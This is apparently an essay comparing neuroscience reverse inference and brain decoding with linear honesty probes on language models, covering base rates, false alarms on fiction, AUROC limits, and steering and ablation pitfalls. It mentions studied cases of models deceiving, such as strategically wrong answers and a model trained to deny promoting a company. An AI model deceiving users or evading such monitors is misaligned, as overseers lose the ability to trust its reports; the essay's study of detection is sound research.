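Smaller regions gave stronger evidence, with a Bayes factor of 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide and 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide. The region that researchers often identify as Broca's area has about the volume of a 28-millimetre cube, so an inference from the whole region would be weak.

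These estimates are rough because BrainMap recorded broad types of task, not the mental processes people used. Some people may have talked silently to themselves during tasks coded as non-linguistic, which would make the region look less selective than it is. *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* warns that false positives from small studies with many tests inflate P(Z | X). They would also inflate P(Z | not X), which would push the ratio of the two towards 1.

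Researchers can do little about how selective a region is, but they can choose tasks that are likely to involve the mental process and look for other evidence of it. Poldrack's example is a study of moral dilemmas in which researchers inferred emotion from brain activity. In dilemmas such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save several others, people took longer to call the act appropriate than to call it inappropriate, while in less personal dilemmas the pattern was reversed. If the delay reflects emotional conflict, as the researchers argued, it supports their inference from the scans.

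### Pain and the choice of prior

A later dispute shows how much the prior matters. Neurosynth, an online database, uses thousands of fMRI papers to estimate how strongly terms such as "pain" are associated with reported activity at each brain location. In 2015, Matthew Lieberman and Naomi Eisenberger used it to argue that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, is selective for pain. Tal Yarkoni, who created Neurosynth, disagreed.

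Yarkoni's *Still not selective* compares two maps of the probability that a study was about pain, given activity at each point in the brain. With a prior of 50 per cent, the probabilities range from about 70 to 90 per cent. With a prior of 3.5 per cent, which is how often "pain" occurs in the database, they peak at 15 to 20 per cent and are at most 10 per cent at most points in the disputed region.

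The two maps are based on the same evidence. A posterior of 85 per cent from a prior of 50 per cent implies a likelihood ratio of 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. With a prior of 3.5 per cent, the same ratio gives a posterior of 17 per cent.

Neurosynth's website used the even prior so that users could compare common terms with rare ones. *Systems-level decoding reveals the cognitive and behavioral profile*, a study that used the same setting, calls it "rather conservative". For rare terms it is the opposite, because raising the prior from 3.5 to 50 per cent multiplies the prior odds by about 28. Yarkoni does not think 3.5 per cent is correct either. That figure measures how often researchers write about pain, which may be very different from how often people feel it, in scanners or elsewhere.

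Lieberman and Eisenberger relied on z-scores, which measure how confidently we can reject the hypothesis that pain and activity in the region are unassociated. A z-score doesn't depend on the prior probability of pain, so it can be high even when the probability of pain given activity in the region is low. Yarkoni's objection seems decisive against any attempt to infer pain from activity in a single study, although the z-scores do support the weaker claim that pain and activity are associated.

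### Three defences

Florian Hutzler argued that researchers should calculate the probabilities within a single task. If a region responds to both words and music, its activity is ambiguous in general, but using a task without music rules out music as an explanation. This defence requires earlier data from the same task, including trials on which the process did not occur. Poldrack accepted Hutzler's analysis but replied that researchers seldom have such data, because they mostly use reverse inference to explain activity they did not expect.

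Edouard Machery proposed comparing two named hypotheses and dropping the prior. The ratio becomes P(Z | X)/P(Z | Y), where Y is a specific rival, such as conflict between two responses, instead of everything other than X. A researcher then needs activation rates for just two processes. However, the ratio shows only which hypothesis the activity supports more, and the other may still be more probable. Suppose activity in a region triples the odds of pain and leaves the odds of a movement task unchanged. The activity favours pain, but with Yarkoni's base rates of 3.5 per cent for pain and 18 per cent for movement, a study that reports it is still more likely to concern movement (18 per cent) than pain (10 per cent).

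A reverse inference also depends on which mental processes are compared. Lieberman and Eisenberger said in reply to Yarkoni that by "selective" they meant only that pain activated the region more reliably than the other processes they were considering (executive function, conflict and salience). Calzavarini and Cevolani connect this to an old objection to inference to the best explanation, that the chosen explanation may be the best of a bad lot.

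Poldrack's own remedy was to measure selectivity on a large scale. He wrote in 2011 that reverse inference can be a very useful source of hypotheses, especially when researchers base it on real data rather than an informal reading of the literature (quoted in Calzavarini and Cevolani). An early attempt to measure selectivity, outlined in Poldrack Lab slides, used scans of 130 people, each doing one of eight tasks. The researchers labelled the tasks with the mental processes that the tasks were thought to involve, using a preliminary cognitive ontology. Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016) define an ontology as a formal description of a field's concepts and the relations between them.

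Large-scale decoding has the most demanding data requirements. It needs scans covering many mental processes, because different processes often produce overlapping activity (Varoquaux, Schwartz and colleagues, 2018, *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping*). The labels also have to mean the same thing in every study, and the classifier has to work outside the laboratory that trained it. *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* reports little evidence that earlier decoders could do so, since their high accuracy on a few specific states came with a heavy dependence on context.

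### Whether decoding patterns avoids the problem

A decoder uses a pattern across many voxels, which may be far more selective than the average activity of a region. The philosophers Guillermo del Pinal and Marco Nathan argued that decoders give reverse inference a new foundation. Researchers can train a decoder on two known processes and apply it to a disputed task in the same experiment, without assuming that any region has a single function.

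Decoders can produce higher likelihood ratios. One classifier correctly identified 93 per cent of painfully hot stimuli and 93 per cent of harmlessly warm ones, so its ratio is 0.93/0.07, or about 13, compared with 2.3 for Broca's area. But the 7 per cent is the false-alarm rate for warmth. For a patient who might be anxious or nauseous instead, we would need the false-alarm rate for those states.

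Weiskopf argues in *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind* that decoding does not solve the problem by itself. He objects first that a classifier uses whatever separates its training conditions. If two tasks require different hand movements, activity in the motor cortex may reveal which task a person is doing without being part of the reasoning under study. He also points out that the most accurate classifier may not give a stable account of where the information is. In one study, adjusting a classifier to make its weight maps more reproducible raised the correlation between maps from 0 to 0.5 but lowered accuracy from about 72 to 50 per cent.

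His most direct example is a study by Knops and colleagues, who trained a classifier to tell leftward from rightward eye movements using activity in the parietal cortex, with about 70 per cent accuracy. They then applied it, unchanged, to scans of people doing arithmetic, treating "right" as addition and "left" as subtraction. It classified 61 per cent of additions and 49 per cent of subtractions correctly. They concluded that the region takes part in computations that underlie both eye movements and arithmetic.

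Weiskopf argues that the result brings back the old ambiguity, because the same pattern can now indicate an eye movement, some part of mental addition, or a more abstract operation that both involve. The transfer was also weak. The classifier answered "right" on 61 per cent of additions and 51 per cent of subtractions, so that answer was only 1.2 times as likely on an addition as on a subtraction.

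Weiskopf distinguishes predictive reverse inference, which needs only a reliable indicator of a process, from functional reverse inference, which also requires that the activity have the function of carrying the process out. A brain signature of deception, he notes, could predict lies well enough to be useful in court without tracking how the brain implements the intention to deceive. His objections are most damaging to the functional kind. (The decoder's dictum, which Ritchie and colleagues describe as a more nuanced relative of reverse inference, goes a step further, from decodable information to what the brain represents.)

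He is right that decoding doesn't remove the need for specificity. In Bayes' theorem, a decoder only changes the meaning of Z from "the region is active" to "the score is above the threshold". We still have to know how often Z happens without X, including in situations outside the training data. This is not a reason to prefer single regions, which have the same problem and usually lower ratios.

### How often a probe's flag is right

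The same calculation applies to honesty probes. In an invented example, a probe flags 95 per cent of deceptive replies and 1 per cent of honest ones, similar to the rates Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for their probe on ordinary chat. The likelihood ratio is 95, which is very strong evidence by the convention above.

Suppose that 1 reply in 1,000 is deceptive. Out of 100,000 replies, the probe would correctly flag 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and wrongly flag 999 of the 99,900 honest ones, so a flagged reply would have about a 9 per cent chance of being deceptive.

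Such a probe could still be very useful. Reviewers could find 95 per cent of the deception by reading the 1,094 flagged replies, about 1 per cent of the total. This is weak reverse inference, in which a flag is a reason to investigate. Treating each flag as proof of deception would be strong reverse inference, and it would be wrong about ten times in eleven.

Now suppose that 5 per cent of the replies are fiction, written openly at a user's request, and that the probe flags 20 per cent of those fictional replies.

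| Kind of reply | Number | Share flagged (%) | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Fiction | 5,000 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Other honest replies | 94,900 | 1 | 949 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 2,044 |

Only 95 of the 2,044 flags are now correct, or about 5 per cent. The probe is no worse at catching deception, and its false-positive rate outside fiction is still 1 per cent. But fiction, which makes up a twentieth of the traffic, produces more false alarms than all other honest replies combined.

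Machery's comparison shows the weakness without base rates. A flag is 95 times as likely on a deceptive reply as on an ordinary honest one, but only 4.75 times as likely on a deceptive reply as on fiction. Hutzler's restriction also helps. A bank's customer-service assistant writes no fiction, so if the other rates stayed the same, a flag there would be right about 9 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.9 per cent on a platform where half the replies were fiction. However, the restriction requires labelled replies from that particular service, and a developer may have no examples of deception from it.

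More evidence can compensate for a low prior. Suppose a second check, such as comparing a reply with the log of what the model did, has a likelihood ratio of 50. This ratio can be multiplied by the probe's only if the errors of the two checks are independent. In that case, flags from both raise the probability of deception from 1 in 1,000 to about 83 per cent (without the fiction). Two probes trained on similar data might both react to fiction, and the second flag would then add little.

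### Estimating the base rate

To interpret a flag as a probability, a developer needs an estimate of how common deception is where the probe will run. The obvious shortcut is to work it out from the probe's own flags. If the probe flags a share q of all replies, catches a share t of the deceptive ones and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then the base rate is

(q − f) / (t − f)

In the example without fiction, q is 1.094 per cent, and the formula correctly gives a base rate of 0.1 per cent. With fiction, q rises to 2.044 per cent. A developer who still believed that f was 1 per cent would calculate a base rate of 1.1 per cent, eleven times the true rate, and would mistake the extra false alarms for more deception.

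Alternatively, people could check a random sample of replies, but this is slow when deception is rare. A sample of 3,000 would contain about three deceptive replies. If reviewers found exactly three, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate of deception would run from roughly 1 in 4,800 to 1 in 340. For the original probe, the chance that a flag is right could then be from 2 to 22 per cent. The reviewers would also have to recognise deception without the probe, which is difficult when the text alone doesn't reveal it.

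A probe with a lower false-positive rate depends less on an uncertain prior, but confirming that rate takes more testing. If 1 reply in 1,000 is dishonest, at least half the flags will be right only if the probe wrongly flags no more than about 1 honest reply in 1,050. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the false-positive rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 honest replies, even if the probe flags none of them, so a test set with a few hundred is too small.

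### What else makes a probe fire

The overall false-positive rate is an average over kinds of text:

P(flag | not deceptive) = Σ (share of that kind among non-deceptive replies) × (flag rate for that kind)

A developer needs a record of how often the probe fires on each kind of traffic. If fiction makes up 5 per cent of traffic, and the probe fires on 20 per cent of fiction and 1 per cent of everything else, the overall rate is about 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.01, or just under 2 per cent. When the mix of traffic changes, the developer can update the shares without retesting the probe, as long as the rate for each kind stays the same.

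Natarajan et al. and Kumar already supply some entries: fiction, harmless role-play, truthful answers from a model whose role calls for a lie, and correct answers from a model instructed to deceive.

Probes need to be tested separately on quoted falsehoods and on discussion of lying. A model that summarises a fraudster's emails has to reproduce false statements, and one that explains how con artists work has to describe deception, but neither is deceiving its user. A probe that responds to false sentences would probably fire on the first, and one that responds to the concept of deception might fire on both. A probe might also respond to uncertainty, and so flag an honest guess. Kumar found that uncertainty explained little of the probes' success, but that doesn't show how often they would flag honest guesses in ordinary use.

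The record of what triggers a probe will always be incomplete, and here the comparison with brain imaging is least encouraging. BrainMap covered thousands of comparisons that other researchers had made for their own purposes, whereas a list of negatives written by a probe's developers contains only the false alarms they thought of. The developers would find others by sampling flags from real use and having people classify the causes, and could then add them to the list.

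### Why a high AUROC can hide both problems

The AUROC compares deceptive replies with honest ones in pairs, so, like Neurosynth's z-scores, it does not depend on the base rate. Accuracy does depend on the base rate, but a balanced test set fixes that rate at one half. In a test set with equal numbers of deceptive and ordinary honest replies, 99 per cent of the example probe's flags would be correct (95 out of 96), compared with 9 per cent when 1 reply in 1,000 is deceptive.

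The AUROC also depends on which honest replies the researchers include. If they include no fiction, the score cannot reflect false alarms on fiction. Including fiction in its natural proportion barely helps, because the AUROC for a mixture of negatives is just the weighted average of the AUROCs for each kind. Suppose the example probe has an AUROC of 0.99 against ordinary honest replies and 0.90 against fiction. With 5 per cent fiction, the combined score is

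0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.9855

The AUROC falls by less than 0.005, which few readers would notice, but the share of flags that are correct falls by almost half.

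## Information that can be decoded but may not be used

If a probe worked on fresh data, beat every baseline and did not flag fiction or role-play, that would be good evidence that the model's activations carry information about deception, but not that the model uses this information when it writes its answers.

Neuroscientists who can decode information from brain activity have often concluded, without separate evidence, that the brain uses it. Ritchie and colleagues call the principle behind this step the decoder's dictum: if a classifier can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, that is strong evidence that the pattern represents the information. Like Kriegeskorte and Douglas, they count a state as a representation only if the system uses the information it carries. They argue that the dictum is false, and they quote experiments and reviews by several developers of decoding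 to show that scientists rely on it.

### The argument for the dictum

The dictum's users seldom defend it explicitly, so Ritchie and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning:

1. If a classifier can tell two conditions apart from patterns of activity, the patterns contain information about the conditions.
2. If the brain represents something in a pattern, there must be a way to decode it, because the brain has to read its own signals.
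3. A representation is a state that carries information about whatever reliably causes it, in a format the rest of the system can use.
4. A linear classifier resembles the brain's own way of reading its signals closely enough to stand in for it.
5. Therefore, if a linear classifier can decode something from a pattern, this is good evidence that the pattern represents it.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, but they do little to support the dictum. The second is that represented information can be decoded, whereas the dictum depends on the converse. The third adds a requirement about format, which excludes cases such as decoding objects from the retina.

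The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise. A neuron can compute something like a weighted sum of its inputs, as a linear classifier does, so information that a linear classifier can extract is available to a later neuron in one step. Kriegeskorte and Douglas add the condition that the neuron must receive input from enough of the pattern. Some neuroscientists go further and define an "explicit" representation as one that a linear readout can extract.

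Ritchie and colleagues reject the inference from this premise. Neuroscientists already agree that the dictum fails for powerful nonlinear classifiers, which can extract information that the brain could not. But linear classifiers are also "greedy", because they use any weighted sum that separates the conditions. That sum need not be the one the brain uses, so a classifier and a neuron can perform the same kind of operation on the same voxels and still extract different information.

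The conclusion that decoding gives no reasonable grounds to infer a representation may be a little too strong. As with reverse inference, successful decoding is evidence for a representation if it is more common where the brain represents the information than where it doesn't. But classifiers succeed so often without a representation that the likelihood ratio must usually be close to 1. Ritchie and colleagues allow that decoding can contribute when other evidence agrees with it.

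### Orientation and motion in the visual cortex

Their best evidence comes from the primary visual cortex (V1), where neuroscientists know a good deal about what the cells do. Many V1 cells respond to lines of a particular orientation, and cells that respond to similar orientations are grouped in columns. A classifier can decode orientation from fMRI scans of V1 very well, which seems to support the dictum.

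But nobody is sure why it works. The columns are arranged on a scale of about 2 millimetres in humans, finer than a typical voxel can resolve. A voxel 3 millimetres wide contains around 40,000 neurons according to *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, so one might expect it to respond about equally to every orientation. Ritchie and colleagues describe three competing explanations:

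- Each voxel happens to contain slightly more cells for some orientations than for others, and the classifier pools many of these weak biases.
- V1 contains a map of the visual field, and its responses to different orientations vary across that map on a much larger scale than the columns.
- The edges of the striped patch produce activity that depends on the direction of the stripes.

If the second or third explanation is right, the classifier uses something other than the columns. V1 would still represent orientation, but the classifier's success would not be the reason to believe that.

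The results for motion count more strongly against the dictum. Most cells in a region called MT+ respond to the direction of motion, while fewer than half of V1 cells are sensitive to motion. Yet a study by Seymour and colleagues classified motion with 86 per cent accuracy in V1 and only 65 per cent in MT+. A later study found that V1 and its neighbours, but not MT+, have a bias in how they respond to different directions, which could explain the difference. Ranking the regions by decoding accuracy would therefore have wrongly identified V1 as the one more specialised for motion.

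This also answers the suggestion that the dictum might hold if researchers applied it only to the regions with the best decoding. If high accuracy were evidence of representation, low accuracy should be evidence against it, but that inference is also unreliable. Dubois and colleagues compared fMRI decoding with single-neuron recordings in areas of the macaque brain that respond to faces. In the areas nearest the front, the neurons clearly distinguished individual faces, but the fMRI decoder could not.

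Part of the difficulty with V1 comes from the scanner and has no counterpart in a language model. An fMRI decoder uses blood oxygen levels averaged over thousands of neurons, a signal that no part of the brain receives, whereas a probe uses the same activation that the next layer receives. In this respect, the fourth premise is more plausible for language models than for brains, because later layers apply weighted sums to the activation (after rescaling it). But a linear classifier can use any difference between two sets of data, whether they come from a brain or a language model. A probe can therefore find any of the thousands of directions along which two sets of prompts differ, and later layers may ignore many of them.

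### Decoding that predicts behaviour

Comparing decoded information with people's behavior gives a better argument that the information is used. Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007) asked people in a scanner to tell visual shapes apart. They reasoned that if people used the information in a region to do the task, that information should be stronger on correct trials than on incorrect ones.

The researchers tested two parts of the visual system: retinotopic cortex, the early areas laid out as maps of the visual field, and the lateral occipital cortex, a later region involved in recognising objects. The shape's category could be decoded from both. In the lateral occipital cortex, it could be decoded on correct trials but not on incorrect ones, while the researchers found no such difference in retinotopic cortex. This suggests that only the information in the lateral occipital cortex might guide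 people's answers.

The study is persuasive because it compares two regions on the same trials. Incorrect trials may contain less data or more moments of inattention, but a general loss of signal from either would probably have shown up in both regions. A loss of attention that affected only the later region could still explain the result.

Kumar's comparison of successful and failed lies, described earlier, similarly tests a deception probe. If the models used the signal the probe detects to produce falsehoods, we would expect the signal to be weaker when the lie failed, but the probe's AUROCs were almost identical for successful and failed lies. The signal resembles the information in retinotopic cortex, which is present whether or not the task succeeds.

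The test can miss a large drop in the probe's signal because the AUROC cannot exceed 1. Suppose the probe's scores for honest answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If successful lies average 8 and failed lies average 5, with the same standard deviation, the AUROC rounds to 1.000 in both cases, even though the signal is more than a third smaller for failed lies. Comparing the average scores would be a better test and would need no new data.

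Ritchie and colleagues accept that predicting behaviour is useful evidence but don't think it justifies the dictum. For example, activity in V1 can predict whether a person sees a visual illusion, although V1 encodes simple features such as brightness and orientation. V1 affects the later regions that produce the judgement. A region may also contain information that correlates with what the brain uses but is in a format that no later region can use.

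Ritchie and colleagues propose looking at the structure of brain activity as well as at whether a classifier succeeds. Psychologists have long modelled judgements by placing stimuli in an abstract space, where similar ones lie close together, and predicting behaviour from the distances. Researchers can build a comparable space from brain activity and test whether it predicts the same behaviour. In one example Ritchie and colleagues give, people rated the similarity of pictures of animals and objects, and the brain activity that best matched their ratings varied along a continuum from animate to inanimate. In the other, people categorised a picture more quickly the further its activity pattern lay from the classifier's boundary, as a psychological theory predicts, because cases near a boundary should be harder to judge.

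A similar test for an honesty probe would check whether distance from its boundary predicts how much more likely the model is to give a false answer than a true one. A score that rises smoothly with this difference would be better evidence than a high AUROC, which only requires the probe to rank honest and dishonest examples in the right order. But this test seems better at showing the format of the information than whether the model uses it. If one region copies the structure of another, and later stages use only the original, distances in the copy will predict behaviour as well as distances in the original.

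### Information for the experimenter and for the brain

*Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, by Lee de-Wit and three colleagues, traces the problem to the word "information". In Claude Shannon's theory of communication, a transmitter sends a signal through a channel to a receiver that decodes it. De-Wit and colleagues argue that brain researchers usually treat themselves as the receiver and ask what they can decode from brain activity, but that to understand the brain, researchers should ask what other parts of the cortex can decode from it.

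They illustrate the difference with a thermostat connected to a heater by a wire. In one design, the heater is on whenever current flows. In another, each pulse of current turns the heater on if it is off, and off if it is on. An engineer who measured only the current could record it perfectly and still not know how it affected the heater. The same signal carries different information for different receivers, or none if it never affects the heater.

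By this standard, a V1 neuron's firing rate is information for the brain only if it affects an area that receives signals from V1, such as area V2. That area might instead respond to the precise timing of the spikes, or only to the combined activity of many cells. A correlation between the firing rate and the person's button presses would not be enough, because the part of the brain that moves the finger almost certainly doesn't receive signals directly from V1.

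The opposite error is to conclude that information is absent because it can't be decoded. A well-encrypted message, for example, looks like noise to anyone without the key. De-Wit and colleagues criticise a study that decoded the spatial layout of scenes, but not their kind, from a brain region called the parahippocampal place area. The region might represent the kind of scene through a few highly specific neurons, which would hardly affect a voxel's signal. Likewise, a probe that finds no sign of deception in a language model may have missed a signal that later layers can use.

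### Weights and patterns

To test whether a model uses a probe's direction, a researcher has to know which direction to test. The probe's weight vector w, the obvious choice, can point well away from the signal. In the earlier two-voxel example, x₁ = s + e and x₂ = e, so the weights w = (1, −1) recover the signal s exactly even though the second voxel contains only noise.

The size of these misleading weights depends on how much noise the channels share. If the two noise terms have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, the best linear weights are proportional to (1, −ρ). The empty channel therefore gets little weight when the correlation is 0.1 and none when the noise is independent. Small weights can also mislead. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that when two voxels are almost equally informative, the fitting procedure may use only one of them.

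Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe how to get from the weights to the pattern that the signal produces in the data. For a decoder with a single score, the conversion is

a = Σw / (wᵀΣw)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the channels. Each entry of the pattern a is the covariance between one channel and the decoder's score, divided by the variance of the score. The guide by the neuroimaging group PennLINC calls this the Haufe transform and computes it from the same covariances. In the example, the score equals s. Its covariance with x₁ is the variance of s, and its covariance with x₂ is zero as long as signal and noise are independent. The pattern is therefore (1, 0), which correctly shows that only the first channel contains the signal.

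The paper's own two-channel example is less tidy but leads to the same conclusion. In jadecci's notes on the example, the correlation with the class label is 0.83 for the first channel and 0.04 for the second.

Which vector to use depends on the purpose. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who needs to know where a function originates to decide which brain tissue to remove. Someone building a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate needs only an accurate readout. A researcher who wants to edit a model's activations needs the same kind of information as the surgeon.

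To see what goes wrong, suppose that s in the two-channel example stands for deception and e stands for some other feature that the model also uses, such as whether the text is fiction. The activation is then s(1, 0) + e(1, 1). Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activation as the model runs. If a researcher steers by adding α(1, −1), the change equals

α(1, −1) = 2α(1, 0) − α(1, 1)

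which raises deception by 2α and also lowers fiction by α. Any change in behaviour could come from either. Steering along the pattern (1, 0) changes deception alone.

Ablation, which means removing a direction, has a similar problem. Ablating the weight vector replaces x with

x′ = x − (w·x)w / (w·w)

and in the example this gives x′ = (e + s/2, e + s/2). The original probe now always scores zero, so the removal looks complete, but half of the signal remains in each channel. If s is +1 for deceptive answers and −1 for honest ones, and e is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a new classifier would still be right 69 per cent of the time. Ablating the pattern (1, 0) leaves (0, e), which contains no signal at all.

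For one common classifier, Fisher's linear discriminant, the converted weights are proportional to the difference between the average activations of the two classes. Marks and Tegmark recommended this direction for truth and found that it influenced a model's output more than the direction from logistic regression did. The conversion can't remove a confound, though. If all the deceptive examples follow an instruction to deceive, both the difference of means and the converted pattern will include the effect of the instruction.

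### Early tests of use in networks

Machine-learning researchers have met the same problem. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using training sets in which a grammatical property, such as the tense of the verb, never helped with the task. Probes could still extract the property from the trained models. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, this showed that a probe can detect a feature that a network has inherited from its word embeddings but does not use.

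A direct way to test whether a model uses some information is to remove it and measure what the model can no longer do. Elazar and colleagues (2021) call this amnesic probing. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's activations, removed the direction the classifier used, and repeated this until no linear classifier could predict the property. They then had BERT predict missing words from the altered activations and measured how much worse its predictions became. How easily a probe could extract a property poorly predicted how much removing it worsened BERT's predictions.

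The method has to repeat the removal because one round can leave some of the signal behind, as in the two-channel example. A second round there would find the direction (1, 1) and remove it too. That would eliminate the signal, but it would also eliminate the other feature, e, and the model might do worse because of that loss. Elazar and colleagues therefore compared each removal with the removal of equally many random directions. This controls for general damage but not for the loss of a particular feature that lies close to the property.

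*Much Easier Said than Done* (Hayne, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) studied individual units in four image-recognition networks. Linear probes relied most on highly selective units, which respond much more to some categories than to others. Removing these units reduced the networks' performance only slightly, and only in some cases. The researchers then systematically removed groups of units with different levels of selectivity and average activity. They found only a weak relationship between units' importance to the probes and their importance to the networks. A combination of selectivity and average activity better predicted the damage.

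Hayne and colleagues suggest that linear decoders work as well as they do because the units they rely on overlap with the ones that matter causally. This conclusion is more moderate than the claim that probes are irrelevant to how networks work. It supports Ivanova and colleagues' suggestion that researchers use probes to choose where to intervene.

### Steering towards the truth

*Inference-Time Intervention*, whose probes came up earlier, is the best-known steering experiment on truthfulness. The researchers chose a small number of attention heads, the components that move information between token positions, and shifted their outputs along directions associated with true answers while the model wrote. This raised the model Alpaca's share of truthful answers from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. When the researchers compared ways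 of choosing the direction, the difference between the heads' average outputs for true and false answers worked better than the probes' own weights, as the two-channel example suggests it should.

This shows that the directions can influence whether a model's answers are true. It is weaker evidence about honesty, because a model may repeat a misconception without tending to deceive. The researchers also found a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness. A model that refuses to commit itself will avoid falsehoods, so a direction that made it more cautious could improve its truthfulness score without affecting its honesty.

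*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) studies a case closer to deception, in which models respond to dangerous requests with answers that sound harmful but are deliberately wrong. The researchers tested the probes on examples with known outcomes and also used them as steering vectors to check that the directions affected what the models did. Steering is the right kind of evidence for a claim that a model uses the decoded information, but it does not show which route the effect takes through the model.

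An informative test would use a model whose deception comes from its weights, such as the one Hollinsworth and colleagues trained to promote Bird Labs and deny doing so. A researcher could remove the probe's direction while the model answers a question about its behaviour, and see whether the denials turn into admissions. The researcher would also need to remove random directions of similar size, to check whether any disturbance has this effect, and ask unrelated questions, to check whether the model has merely become more likely to say yes.

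If the denials stopped and nothing else changed, this would be good evidence that they depend on something along that direction. If they continued, the researcher could not yet conclude that the model does not use that direction.

### Redundancy can hide use

A network may contain several pathways that are each sufficient to produce the same behaviour, so removing one doesn't change that behaviour. In one version of this, called the hydra effect, other components compensate when researchers disable one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* analyses the simplest case. An input X is either 0 or 1. Two internal components, A and B, each copy X, and the output Y is 1 if at least one of them is 1.

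Suppose X = 1 means the model has a reason to deceive, and Y = 1 means it deceives. A researcher who has found A with a probe ablates it by setting it to 0. B still equals X, so the output does not change. The researcher might conclude that the model does not use A, and someone who ablated only B might conclude the same about B. Both would be wrong, since ablating A and B together stops the deception.

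Finding the smallest set of components that explains the behaviour doesn't help. The output is always correct whether we keep A and ablate B or keep B and ablate A. "The model uses A" and "the model uses B" are therefore equally simple and fit the data equally well, and we can find no reason in the system to prefer either.

Setting a component to 1 when the input X is 0 does help. Forcing A to 1 makes the output 1 whatever the input is, but if only B mattered, the output would be 0 when X = 0. This rules out the explanation that only B matters, and forcing B to 1 likewise rules out the explanation that only A matters. That leaves the correct explanation, that both components matter.

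In terms of honesty probes, steering can reveal a use that ablation misses. The reverse is also possible. If the output were 1 only when A and B were both 1, the results would be as follows:

| Intervention | Output is "A or B" | Output is "A and B" |
|---|---|---|
| Set A to 0 when X = 1 | Still 1 | Falls to 0 |
| Set A to 1 when X = 0 | Rises to 1 | Still 0 |
| Set A and B to 0 when X = 1 | Falls to 0 | Falls to 0 |
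| Set A and B to 1 when X = 0 | Rises to 1 | Rises to 1 |

The model uses A in both cases, but either intervention alone would fail to detect that use in one of them. Researchers testing a deception direction should therefore both remove it where the model deceives and add it where the model is honest.

Two components are easy to test together, but a model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer has 1,024 heads, which form 523,776 pairs and about 178 million sets of three. Redundant pathways may also operate only in some contexts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls it an open problem to find interventions that separate such pathways.

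### Interventions can create a new route

Interventions can also mislead researchers, because they may change behaviour through a pathway that the model does not normally use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites Makelov and colleagues, who found that replacing part of an activation can have this effect.

Suppose, for example, that an activation contains two numbers, (c, d). The first is +1 when the model is deceiving and −1 when it is honest, but no later layer uses it. The second can affect what the model writes, but it is always 0 in ordinary use. The model's deception depends on another part of the network.

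A probe with weights (1, 1) classifies every example perfectly, since its score is simply c. Now suppose that a researcher takes an honest run, with activation (−1, 0), and replaces its component along the direction (1, 1) with the component from a deceptive run, (1, 0). The scores of the two runs differ by 2, so the replacement adds (1, 1):

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number, d, has changed from 0 to 1, a value it never has in normal operation, and this changes the model's behaviour. Replacing c alone would have no effect because no later layer uses it, and replacing d alone would have no effect because it is 0 in both runs. The researcher, who has a perfect probe and a successful intervention on the same direction, might wrongly conclude that the model uses this direction to deceive.

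This error is easiest to make when steering strongly, because large additions are likely to produce activations that the model would never compute itself. Researchers can check for it by splitting the direction into parts and intervening on each, and by comparing the altered activations with the range in ordinary text. Either check would expose the problem in the example. Removing the direction from deceptive runs would also help. The removal turns (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5), and if later layers respond only to positive values of d, the model still deceives.

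### What full access to a network adds

To show that the brain uses a pattern of activity, neuroscientists would have to trace its effects from one area to the next, but fMRI records only the activity. They can also disturb the brain with magnetic pulses or study people with brain damage, but the pulses and the damage affect whole patches of tissue, so neither can remove just one direction from a pattern.

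With a language model, a researcher can record every activation without measurement noise, rerun exactly the same input, and change one number at one position. The researcher can also test de-Wit's question about the receiver experimentally, by changing what a single later layer receives while every other layer gets the original activation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this full access, together with the ability to build null models, as an advantage that other sciences lack.

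Full access to a model makes some of the neuroscientists' objections much less serious. Researchers can check whether later layers respond to the feature a probe detects, so they need not be left with a lasting mystery like the source of orientation decoding in V1. The other objections still apply if researchers measure only the probe's accuracy. The probe is then no better evidence that the model uses the information than a decoder on a brain scan is that the brain does, because the researchers haven't used the extra access.

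Researchers who can change any activation in a model still have to choose which ones, or which combinations, to change. An intervention that changes the model's behaviour is more informative than one that doesn't, provided that the effect is larger than that of changing random directions and the altered activations stay within the model's normal range. If removing one direction doesn't change behaviour, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it, since a large network could store the same information in many other places.

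## Decoding for prediction and decoding for explanation

A developer who only wants to flag deceptive answers may object that it doesn't matter whether the model uses the information a probe detects, as long as the probe flags those answers reliably. The developer can leave it to others to explain how the probe works.

Hebart and Baker (2017), in *Deconstructing multivariate decoding for the study of brain function*, accept decoding for prediction as legitimate but distinguish it from decoding for interpretation, which is what most neuroscientists have in mind. Researchers decoding for prediction want the highest possible accuracy on new data and don't mind where the information comes from. When the goal is interpretation, they want to learn what the brain does, and any accuracy reliably above chance can be a finding. Engineers developed the classifiers for prediction, and neuroscientists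 later adopted them for interpretation, often without noticing that interpretation requires extra assumptions.

In a 2006 competition in Pittsburgh, entrants used fMRI data to predict how people had rated segments of films for features such as objects, sounds and emotions. The winners were data scientists who admitted to knowing little about the brain. Many of the voxels their classifier used lay in the ventricles, which are fluid-filled cavities, so it may have relied on head movements and other bodily changes. The predictions were excellent but revealed little about how the brain responds to films, and the next year the organisers added a separate prize for neuroscience.

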